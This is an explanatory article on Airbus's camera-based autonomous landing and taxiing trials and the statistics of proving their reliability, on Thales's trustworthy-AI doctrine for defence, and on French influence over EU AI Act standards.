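Airbus has flown a real version of the runway camera. Its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) began in June 2018 and ended two years later. By then, an A350-1000 airliner had taxied, taken off and landed using cameras and image recognition, which Airbus called a world first. But the aircraft made far fewer of these flights than some press reports suggested, and they provide little evidence of how often such a system would fail.

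### The ATTOL flights

Airbus tested take-offs first. On 18 December 2019, two pilots and three engineers made eight take-offs from Toulouse-Blagnac in four and a half hours. Airbus (2020) announced the flights on 16 January 2020. The announcement doesn't give the aircraft model, but Rocchi identifies it as an A350-1000 in *Airbus successfully tested its first fully automatic vision-based take-off*.

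The pilots lined the aircraft up on the runway, engaged the autopilot, moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting and then monitored the aircraft. It kept to the centreline by itself and raised its nose at the speed entered in the system. Both pilots were ready to take over, according to The Independent's *Airbus completes pilotless take-offs for first time*.

The landings followed in April 2020, also at Toulouse. They used software from Wayfinder, a machine-learning project at Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley. Stoschek writes in *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone* that this was the first time the software had guided the aircraft, and that the team wanted to build autonomy systems that could be certified.

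When the project ended in June, Airbus (2020) reported more than 500 test flights, about 450 of which only gathered video for developing the algorithms. Six flights tested autonomous operation, with five take-offs and landings each, or about 30 landings in total. The announcement doesn't give a purpose for the remaining flights, roughly 45 of them. AVweb's *Airbus Completes Autonomous Airliner Experiment* nevertheless reported over 500 successful autonomous flights.

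According to AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020), the pilots did not intervene on the autonomous flights. Airbus's announcement doesn't describe the weather or give the aircraft's distance from the centreline at touchdown.

### Cameras in place of radio beams

Airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, usually with the Instrument Landing System (ILS). A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway sends two overlapping radio signals, one stronger to the left of the centreline and the other stronger to the right. A receiver on the aircraft compares them. If they are equally strong, the aircraft is on the centreline. Otherwise, the difference shows which way the autopilot must steer. A second transmitter does the same for the angle of descent. Engineers can calculate what the receiver should output at any position, and monitors at the airport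 switch the signals off if they drift.

A camera system has to work out the aircraft's position from how the runway looks, and nobody can write a complete requirement for that task. The learned part of the system may still be fairly small. Airbus describes image recognition as replacing the instrument landing system (ILS), which suggests that the cameras supply the aircraft's position and a conventional autopilot steers.

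Automatic landing today requires a certified aircraft, suitable ground equipment, authorised procedures and a trained crew, according to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*. Onboard cameras could remove the need for the ground equipment, and they would keep working where someone is jamming satellite navigation.

### From DragonFly to Optimate

In November 2020, Airbus UpNext, the subsidiary that led ATTOL, launched DragonFly, a follow-up that covered more of the flight. In tests that Airbus (2023) announced in January 2023, an A350-1000 responded to the simulated incapacitation of a crew member by planning a new route that took account of terrain, weather and flight zones, and by communicating with air traffic control and the airline. The project also tested automatic landing. On the ground at Toulouse, the system gave audio alerts about obstacles, helped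 control speed and guided the crew to the runway. The French civil aviation authority partly funded the project, and ONERA and Thales were among the partners.

Airbus lists automatic landing in any weather as one of DragonFly's aims. Ordinary cameras can't see through fog, so they could not achieve this alone. In its 2023 announcement, Airbus didn't give the number of automatic landings or say which functions used machine learning.

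The next project, Optimate, concentrated on taxiing. To avoid running an airliner's engines for every test, UpNext fitted an electric truck with a copy of the A350 cockpit. FlightGlobal reported that the truck carried lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and GPS. Using the call sign OPTI1, it simulated a gate departure at Toulouse airport and taxied automatically, in coordination with air traffic control. Optimate also worked on preventing collisions and on a virtual assistant that interprets air traffic control instructions.

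In May 2024, Airbus expected its Optimate project to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350-1000 by the end of that year and to finish with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft (Airbus, 2024). In June 2026, it still described that mission as yet to come (Airbus, 2026). Comoglio (2026) reported on 10 October that Optimate had concluded after three years and 500 hours of tests on the tarmac.

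Airbus has not announced a certified product based on any of these functions. At the VivaTech trade fair in June 2026, it showed a Vision Landing Application, which analyses the runway in real time, but called it "far from commercial certification". The company describes the A350 mission as the last research step before it decides whether to industrialise the technology. In its 2026 account of the research, Airbus does not mention Wayfinder and says it has moved its main development work to a centre in Europe.

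In IO+'s *How Airbus is building Europe's autonomous defense shield* (2026), Matthieu Gallas, who leads Airbus's research on autonomous systems, describes certification as the biggest bottleneck. He says authorities are used to systems with predictable outcomes and would have to adopt a statistical approach for AI.

### How much can 30 landings prove?

Suppose all 30 automatic landings were flawless. The formula used earlier for test images, (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%, gives the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with n successes at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly 3/n:

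| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The ATTOL landings belong between the first two rows. Five landings on one flight probably had similar light and weather, and if they were all at the same airport, they also shared the runway. At worst, each flight counts as a single trial. Even if all 500 flights had ended in a perfect automatic landing, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, or six failures a day for an airline with 1,000 daily landings.

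The same formula applies to flight hours. The limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To demonstrate a rate below that, an aircraft would have to fly three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years.

Butler and Finelli established this limit for ordinary software in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

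They also checked whether fixing faults along the way would help. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should put even odds on a failure within the next 1,000 hours. To put the same odds on a failure within the next billion hours, the observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure or start with very strong reasons for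 confidence. They also consider the target reasonable, because at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Simulation can supply far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and its checks of each answer can be trusted. If a runway camera were tested on a billion simulated landings using synthetic images like those in LARD, the result would be only as good as the images.

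The highest reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini say that readers have often wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

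A more serious objection is that airliners already fly with software whose failure rate nobody has measured, so a camera should not have to meet a stricter standard. Part of the answer is that conventional software might contain no dangerous faults at all, which would make its failure rate zero. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence for this. The same argument cannot be made for a camera whose developers already know that it misreads some images.

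### Two sources of position

Engineers can instead design the aircraft so that the camera doesn't have to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. For example, Airbus wants vision to provide an additional, independent source of position. The aircraft could compare the position estimated from the camera with the one from radio guidance, and abandon the landing if the two disagree. It would then be in danger only if both were wrong in the same way.

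Suppose the camera gives a misleading position on one landing in 10,000 and the radio guidance on one in 100,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on one landing in a billion. Engineers could support the two rates with 30,000 and 300,000 failure-free landings, far fewer than the three billion needed to support the combined rate directly.

The savings depend entirely on the systems failing independently. If two camera systems from different teams each failed on one landing in 1,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on one landing in a million. But if both failed only in low sun, which occurs on 1% of landings, each would fail on 10% of those landings. Even if their errors in low sun were otherwise unrelated, both would fail on one landing in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%), which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in ordinary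 software, where some inputs are harder than others for every program.

Experiments have found the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using different versions still reduces the risk of failure, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

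Engineers also cannot confirm by testing that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's safety a thousandfold.

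A camera and a radio receiver are a better pair than two cameras because they rely on different physics. Fog affects the camera but not the ILS, and jamming affects satellite navigation but not the camera. Both could still fail because of a shared power supply, a shared computer or a wrong entry in the runway database. Designers can look for such common causes and remove them, but can't be sure they have found them all. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities have often turned out to be wrong.

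Airbus wants to use vision at remote airstrips without ground equipment and in places where satellite navigation fails. If both conditions apply at once, there is no radio position to check the camera against. The redundancy argument is therefore strongest at well-equipped airports, where the aircraft least needs the camera.

### Monitors, pilots and easier tasks

A monitor is a separate component that checks the camera's output and rejects results that look wrong. It might check each new runway position against the previous one and the aircraft's speed. If the camera's output is misleading on one landing in 10,000, the monitor must miss no more than one in 100,000 of those errors to keep undetected failures to one in a billion landings.

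To demonstrate that miss rate, the monitor would have to catch all of 300,000 independent camera errors. At one error per 10,000 landings, collecting that many would take three billion landings, which is the original problem again. Engineers can create errors artificially, but then they must assume that these resemble real ones. A simple conventional monitor may be easier to prove correct than the camera, but proving that it applies its rule correctly doesn't show that the rule catches every dangerous error.

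Pilots can also check the camera, as they did throughout ATTOL. If they caught 99 camera errors out of 100, an error rate of one in 10,000 would fall to one in a million, still 1,000 times too high for a landing in which an uncorrected error is catastrophic. This also assumes that pilots can see the runway when the camera can't, but glare may affect both. In the emergency DragonFly simulated, a crew member was incapacitated, which would leave nobody to take over in an aircraft with a single pilot.

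The remaining option is to start with a function whose failure does less harm. Taxiing is a sensible choice because slow collisions near the gates are costly but rarely fatal, according to CarSifu's *Truck with Airbus A350 controls showcases automated taxiing*. An audio alert about an obstacle is an even easier place to start, if pilots keep looking out of the window. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements, as long as society openly decides to accept the risk.

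If Optimate's 500 hours of tests had passed without a failure, which Airbus has not claimed, engineers could conclude only that the failure rate was below about six per 1,000 hours. But 1,000 aircraft that each taxied for an hour a day would collect 365,000 hours in a year, enough to support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours if they passed without a failure. The aircraft could also run the camera system during every landing without letting it steer, so that engineers could compare its results with the ILS. At three landings a day each, they would take about 100 days to reach the 300,000 landings calculated above as necessary to support an error rate of one in 100,000.

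This assumes that the camera's model stays the same. If engineers retrain it after an error, the earlier landings are no longer direct evidence about the new model, which could have a new fault. Experience with taxiing is also weak evidence about landing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software systems are, so nobody can calculate how much of a good record on one task carries over to another. The landings would also come mostly from airports with an ILS, not from the remote airstrips where Airbus hopes to use the camera.

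## How does Thales apply trustworthy AI to defence?

Thales, the French electronics and defence company that helped found Confiance.ai, applies the same doctrine of trustworthy AI to civil and military systems. Airbus can limit a runway camera to the airports and weather in which it has tested the camera, but an army cannot restrict tank-detection software in this way because the enemy decides where the tanks go and how to hide them.

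### From a slogan to engineering tasks

Thales launched its TrUE AI doctrine at the Paris Air Show in June 2019. According to AIN's *AI Is Opportunity Not Threat, Says Thales* (2019), the company thought AI had a "perception problem". TrUE stood for transparent, understandable and ethical. According to Shephard Media's *Paris Air Show*, "transparent" originally meant that users can see the data behind a conclusion, "understandable" that the AI can explain and justify its results, and "ethical" that it follows standards, laws and human rights.

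None of these three words means that the AI must be right. Thales has since added that requirement. In a Thales position paper of June 2026, the "R" stands for "reliable", whereas before it was only the second letter of "transparent". The company also now has a four-part test, under which AI must be valid, explainable, secure and responsible. A valid system does everything it is supposed to do and nothing else.

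Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from January 2026, describes the engineering work behind these words. For an imaginary detector that marks tanks in aerial images, it might look like this:

| Requirement | What engineers produce | Example for the tank detector |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A description of the operating conditions, data quality requirements, and test results compared with set limits | Rates of missed tanks and false alarms in woods, towns and dust |
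| Explainable | Reasons that suit the user, and records that suit the designer and auditor | The part of the image behind a detection, and the training data and model version |
| Secure | Tests against attacks, protected data, and a way to recover | Results on images that an expert has altered to hide a tank |
| Responsible | Named roles, legal checks and rules for human control | A record of who approved an action and what they had seen |

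Engineers can test validity and security directly. Responsibility mostly concerns people, so a detector could pass every technical test and still be used in an unlawful attack.

Explanations can also mislead by making a wrong answer convincing. Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025) gives the example of an early version of ChatGPT that was asked whether an elephant egg or a whale egg was heavier. It chose the elephant egg and gave a well-organised argument. Thales therefore distinguishes explainable AI from AI that is merely persuasive. In defence, an operator with little time might accept an equally fluent explanation from a system that had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

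Before any of this work, engineers have to decide which functions should use AI. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, co-author Fateh Kaakai calls this choice "a first layer of safety". He considers object detection and decision support suitable, and points out that airliners' flight controls contain no AI. The aviation standard that his committee is writing is still a draft, so he goes too far when he tells passengers that an existing framework "guarantees the safe integration of AI".

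### Why Thales prefers hybrid AI

Thales argues that learned models often lack transparency and robustness and need a lot of data and energy, while explicit rules alone can work poorly under uncertainty. Hybrid AI, which combines the two, should be easier to interpret and validate.

For example, a learned detector could find vehicles while a rule checks their movements. If the detector places the same tank 500 metres apart in two images taken two seconds apart, the tank would have to be moving at 900 km/h, so the rule rejects the match. Engineers can read and test this rule without understanding the detector's neural network. But the rule catches only impossible movements, so it would miss a tractor that the detector mistakes for a tank, because the tractor moves at a believable speed.

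Developers can also use physics during training. A physics-informed neural network typically learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

loss = error on the examples + λ × violation of the physical equations

The number λ sets how much weight the physics has in training. The equations can make up for a shortage of examples, which is useful in defence. But training rarely brings the second part to exactly zero, so the network learns to follow the equations approximately, with no guarantee that it always will.

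Hybrid systems also give engineers more to verify, and the white paper calls for new ways to test how the learned and rule-based parts interact. The term "hybrid" is also so broad that a certifier can learn very little from it alone. Thales applies it to reinforcement learning and to language models connected to a document search, neither of which necessarily contains a rule that an inspector could check.

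Progress has been slower than planned. The Confiance.ai roadmap in *Methods and tools for trusted AI* (Mattioli and Gelin, 2021) put hybrid AI and high-criticality uses in the final stage, ending in 2024, but CSIA has taken over most of the hybrid AI work.

### cortAIx and its products

Thales announced cortAIx, its organisation for AI in critical systems, on 28 March 2024. It has three parts. Labs does research, Factory turns AI for command systems and mission planning into products, and Sensors builds AI into equipment such as radars and cameras. Thales (2024) reported more than 600 experts at the launch. By June 2026 the company reported over 800, in France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

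Thales says that more than 100 of its products and services contain AI. One is the TALIOS pod, which the Rafale fighter carries for reconnaissance and targeting. In 2024 Thales said that onboard AI would analyse the pod's images during the flight, 100 times faster than before. Previously, analysts had to wait for the images on the ground. The company also says that AI in its AirMaster radar classifies targets in a few tenths of a second. Thales claims that AI helps a French-British mine-hunting system cover an area ten times faster than traditional crewed systems and detect and classify mines four times faster.

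All these figures measure speed and come from the manufacturer. The announcements give no rates for missed mines or wrongly identified targets, which a buyer would need to judge validity.

Other French arms companies have joined the effort. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, signed a partnership with cortAIx in November 2025 to develop "controlled and supervised" AI for air combat (Dassault Aviation, 2025). In February 2026 the warship builder Naval Group agreed to take a 20% stake in cortAIx France, according to *Sovereign AI center to be established for naval defense systems in France* (Taylor, 2026). The two companies plan to set up a centre near Naval Group's site in the south of France and to apply AI to electronic warfare, training and logistics, among other uses.

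Command systems are the latest market. In September 2026 Thales presented HexaForce, which uses language models and AI agents to help military staff. The company wants it to let a headquarters process 1,000 targets a day instead of 100, according to *Thales Unveils HexaForce* (2026). Thales is also competing with Systematic and ChapsVision for contracts on Arcadia, the French military staff's future AI command platform. La Lettre's *Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards du programme anti-Palantir* (2026) values that programme in the billions of euros.

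### When the enemy changes the test

The white paper gives the example of an enemy who covers tanks with vegetation overnight, so that the detector misses more of them in the morning. Fighting also leaves craters, debris and dust that change how the scene looks. Engineers can't list all these conditions in advance, and an operational design domain may be out of date a day after it is written.

An adversary also makes the usual test statistics less reliable. A test estimates how often a detector fails in conditions like those of the test, but an enemy looks for conditions that make the detector fail. If one type of camouflage causes all the misses and appears on 1% of the tanks in the test images, the enemy could put it on every tank the following week.

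The enemy could also attack the software. Thales has a "Friendly Hacking" team that tries to break the company's own AI, and it has altered the pixels of a tank image so that a recognition system saw an ambulance. Thales says safety and security overlap because a harmful change to an image can come from an attacker or from nature.

Replacement data are hard to get because military images are often scarce or secret. Thales adapts models trained for similar tasks, and it can train a model across several sites without moving their data. It also uses simulation, which raises the same doubt about realism as the synthetic runways.

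Thales admits that repeating the full W-shaped lifecycle for every update would take too long and cost too much. It proposes incremental qualification, still a research goal, in which authorities would approve a series of small changes. The white paper calls on industry and the approving authorities to work out how to trade some safety and security against the mission's aims, assess the resulting risk and report it to military command.

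Updates are technically difficult because a small change can have a large effect. In conventional software, engineers can often confine a change to one module and retest whatever depends on it, but retraining a network can change its behaviour on any image. Engineers can rerun the old tests automatically, but if they keep choosing updates by their scores on the same images, the scores will come to overstate how well the network performs on new ones.

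They will also have very little evidence about the new camouflage. If the updated detector finds every tank in 30 independent images of it, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, by the calculation used for the Airbus landings. False alarms may be a bigger problem, and a commander needs to know what share of marked objects are tanks more than whether the update passed. Suppose the detector examines 10,000 objects, ten of which are tanks. If it finds nine of the tanks and wrongly marks 1% of everything else, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about one marked object in twelve is a tank.

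Thales distinguishes AI that learns continuously during missions from AI that changes only between them. The second kind is safer because there is time, however short, to test it again after each change.

For missions, the white paper relies on runtime assurance, in which monitors watch the system in use and switch to a backup or a reduced function when something goes wrong. Thales expects this to matter more as AI becomes more autonomous. But a monitor needs a description of normal conditions, and those keep changing in a war. An enemy who learns what triggers the monitor could use it to switch the system off. In a drone swarm, the monitors would have to coordinate, possibly while the enemy is jamming their radio links.

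### Who checks the claims?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so nobody can use it to enforce traceability in them. Thomas Delavallade of Thales says the company designs for full traceability anyway, so that after a mistake investigators could find out how a model reached its decision and which training data it relied on.

In France, two bodies do most of the checking. The DGA, the defence procurement agency, buys weapons and tests whether they meet the requirements. The other body is AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency, which dates from 1 May 2024. Its director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI and also signs contracts, according to the Ministère des Armées. The first director, Bertrand Rondepierre, began his career at the DGA and helped Villani prepare the 2018 national strategy, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé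 pour l’IA de défense*. AMIAD also runs its own projects, including Pendragon, a force of robots under collective AI control that the army is due to receive by 2027, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense*.

AMIAD sets technical policy, buys AI and develops it. This keeps expertise in one place and should speed up decisions, but it combines roles that civil aviation separates, since EASA neither buys nor builds the aircraft it certifies. Thales also contributes to a defence AI standards group that AMIAD and the DGA oversee, and the French state is one of Thales's largest shareholders. Companies also help write civil standards, but outsiders can comment on EASA's proposals, while the results of military tests are usually secret.

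Some tests pit one team against another. In 2023 the Friendly Hacking team won a DGA challenge by extracting training data from a model meant to be protected against this. The Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced two winners of a later challenge on securing AI. These contests can expose security weaknesses, but not errors of law.

The rules of war apply whatever technology an army uses. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including France, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish it. If an update changes what a weapon can recognise and attack,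 lawyers may have to repeat the review, which would be hard in a few days.

### Human control and legitimacy

France rejects lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, took this position at Saclay on 5 April 2019, in a speech cited in Vie publique's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. France does allow work on weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. In United Nations talks, it has supported banning the first kind and regulating the second.

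Thales's position is similar but less specific. In its 2022 Digital Ethics Charter, the company promises to maintain human control of AI systems. *AI for Critical Systems* allows people to delegate parts of critical functions under controlled conditions, and notes that some decisions, such as a car's emergency braking, are too fast for human approval. The same reasoning could apply to a ship's defence against missiles. The 2026 white paper has no rule on when a machine may use force.

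Human control can also become a formality. An officer who checks 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. With 1,000 targets, the goal for HexaForce, the officer has 29 seconds for each unless the headquarters adds staff. Delavallade warns of automation bias, in which people check a system less and less because it usually works. Commanders could measure this in exercises by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers reject.

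Better engineering cannot answer some critics' objections. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Others make a similar point about systems that only advise. A test can show that a detector recognises tanks, but not that an attack is justified or that the buyer should have the system. These critics worry that the word "trustworthy" may then lend legitimacy to a use that nobody has examined. By contrast, Ferey (2025), in *Sous le feu des normes*, counts it among the benefits of defence standards that they contribute to the legitimacy of military equipment.

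In 2019 David Sadek, who directed Thales's AI research, told Breaking Defense that it was "not up to Thales to decide what is or is not ethical", and that its job was to give customers the technology to apply their own principles. A good argument for this division of labour is that few people would want an arms company to decide which wars are just. Reliability also matters morally, because a detector that mistakes an ambulance for a tank can get the people inside killed.

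But the argument depends on someone else examining the use, and secrecy makes it hard for parliament or the public to know whether anyone has. The argument is even weaker for exports. The French government must license them, but Thales chooses which customers to pursue, and its doctrine has included the word "ethical" from the start.

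## How much has French industry shaped the AI Act's standards?

The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems but sets binding duties for makers of civil "high-risk" AI. Under Article 15, for example, their systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act gives no figure for "appropriate", and European technical standards are supposed to explain what makers should do. The French state has worked to influence these standards since 2021. French experts hold posts in the committee that writes them, but so little is public about its members and meetings that outsiders can't tell how much of the text the French experts wrote.

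### How a standard gets legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard, cited in the EU's Official Journal, that gives a presumption of conformity with a law to those who follow it. Since 1985, EU product laws of this kind have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

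1. The Commission asks for standards. It sent its first request for AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, and amended it in 2025. The ten subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. Experts write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend and advise, but they don't write or vote.
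3. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. The national bodies then vote, with AFNOR voting for France.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a maker who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

Following a standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to show from scratch that its system meets the law. The people who write the standard therefore greatly influence what the law means in practice.

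Suppose a camera keeps a lift's doors open while someone is in the way. It misses one person in 1,000 in normal light and one in 100 in dim light. If a standard capped the miss rate at twice its normal-light level anywhere within the operating conditions, the camera would fail. If the standard let makers choose and document their own limit, the same camera would pass. A third version might require a mathematical proof that tiny changes to the pixels never change the camera's output, which would not test dim light. Each is a defensible reading of "robustness", and a company with an engineer on the committee drafting the standard can argue for the one its products already meet.

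*Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA* (2024), a report by the French AI industry association Hub France IA on a joint project with AFNOR, likewise tells French companies that they can help define how the law applies, as well as anticipate it, by taking part in standardisation through AFNOR.

The drafters can't write whatever they like, though. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after its citation.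 But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and complies with the law, so the committee would choose between two lawful tests for the lift camera.

### The French effort

In May 2021 the government put AFNOR in charge of the *Grand Défi*'s standardisation pillar, to create standards that would support the certification of critical systems that use AI. A consultation that summer had about 260 French participants, according to conference papers from the energy association ATEE (2025).

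The French state openly wanted influence over standards. Hub France IA lists three aims for AFNOR's work: a national strategy, an organised community of experts, and a greater capacity to promote standards "of interest to France". AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) still presents standards as part of industrial policy and says France intends to help set the rules.

AFNOR and Hub France IA also tried to recruit smaller companies. Their themed workshops in 2022 and 2023 drew 251 attendances, with repeat visitors counted each time they came. Participants said that companies using AI had no knowledge of standards. AI suppliers knew more, but worried that small firms could not afford to buy and apply the standards. Start-ups and small companies had not set aside the resources to follow the standards work. This suggests that large companies, many of which already had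 standards departments, were best able to represent France.

Confiance.ai gave French industry another route into standards work. Terrier writes that the CEA, one of the programme's founders, sits on ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees and takes part in Adra-e, a European project that monitors AI standards and makes recommendations. According to *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the programme prepared its methods for the expected European rules and also contributed to those rules, including "in support of standards". Its successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association, has a working group that organises contributions to ISO and CEN-CENELEC. The association tells standards writers that they can build on its methods, and that early alignment could reduce the cost of complying later.

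ActuIA went further, crediting the French initiative with serving as the technical framework for the Commission's April 2021 proposal. That is hard to believe of Confiance.ai, which was only three months old at the time.

The national test laboratory LNE, which worked on EASA's MLEAP study, has experience in testing and certification. In 2021 it launched a certificate for the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. LNE had its own audit criteria years before Europe had a quality management standard for the AI Act. This could have made its experts useful to the committee, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of its criteria ended up in a European standard.

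In 2022 Confiance.ai also agreed with VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, to work towards a joint label for trustworthy AI. A label can show customers that a product passed certain tests, but it doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Its main value for standards would have been that France and Germany came to the committee with similar ideas about what to measure.

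### Following one proposal

Hub France IA names two European projects that France was influencing, one on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the other on a catalogue of risks.

The first seems to match BSI's *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation*, a proposal that the British standards body published for comment. The proposed standard would have applied to companies that develop AI or build it into other devices, which describes most of the founders of Confiance.ai. Its model would have included a set of characteristics for assessing how trustworthy a product is, much like Confiance.ai's trust attributes.

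The resemblance doesn't prove that the idea was French. In 2022 VDE published its own specification, whose title also refers to "AI trustworthiness characterisation", so the proposal could have come from France, Germany or both.

By November 2024 the committee had a working draft called the "AI trustworthiness framework", probably a later form of the same project. StandICT.eu, which supports experts who work on standards, describes it in *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) as a set of high-level requirements for AI systems in every sector. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the framework answers five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It has since become prEN 18229, a draft standard in several parts.

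The purpose changed along the way, from a characterisation, which describes a product so that a customer can decide which attributes matter, to requirements that every product has to meet. Confiance.ai's list of attributes also included robustness and human control, but the five subjects come straight from the AI Act, and anyone who started from the Act would have chosen the same headings. This history shows at most that a subject France treated as a priority became one of the committee's main drafts. It doesn't show that any French wording survived.

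The risk catalogue may have had less effect. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, includes a checklist for AI risk management among the committee's unfinished work. If this checklist is the French project, it will be a technical report, which sets no requirements and cannot give a presumption of conformity.

### Counting seats

Around 200 people registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness.

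A few of the French experts involved are publicly named. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Patrick Bezombes of France as convenor and Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi of Italy as chair in its entry on the transparency part of the framework. Another French expert, Lauriane Aufrant, has contributed to work on logging, risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, according to StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant*.

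These positions are useful because a convenor runs the meetings and decides when a group has reached agreement, and an expert who works on four drafts can keep them consistent. But a convenor is supposed to be neutral, and may have to drop a national proposal to get a text that others accept. The convenor of Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies across Europe.

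There is no published total for French seats or editorships. According to the European Commission, the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An expert appointed by AFNOR could work for Thales, a university or the French office of an American company. Someone with access to the platform could therefore count AFNOR's experts but not how many of them come from French industry.

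A researcher could measure influence by comparing France's comments on each draft with the next version to see which suggestions the committee accepted, which a list of names can't show. But under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part, and participants are not allowed to reveal who said what without permission.

A shortage of experts probably increases the influence of those who attend. Aufrant writes that there are too few to meet all the Commission's requests, and StandICT.eu publicly appealed for experts in accuracy and robustness. France had spent years training engineers in these subjects. This is a good reason to expect some French influence on the robustness text, though it isn't evidence that France shaped any particular sentence.

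### Does industry dominate the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work, and that big technology firms in particular have too many seats. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

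The European Commission replied that writing technical specifications takes industrial expertise, and that companies are their main users. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but a weaker one to disclosure, since an Airbus engineer could take part just as well after disclosing who pays her.

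The Commission also cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, though it admits that it has no official statistics. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint is partly about consultants whose clients are unknown. If some of the independents work for large companies, the four groups together might not be a majority. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, because an expert who joins one call a year counts as much as one who writes the draft.

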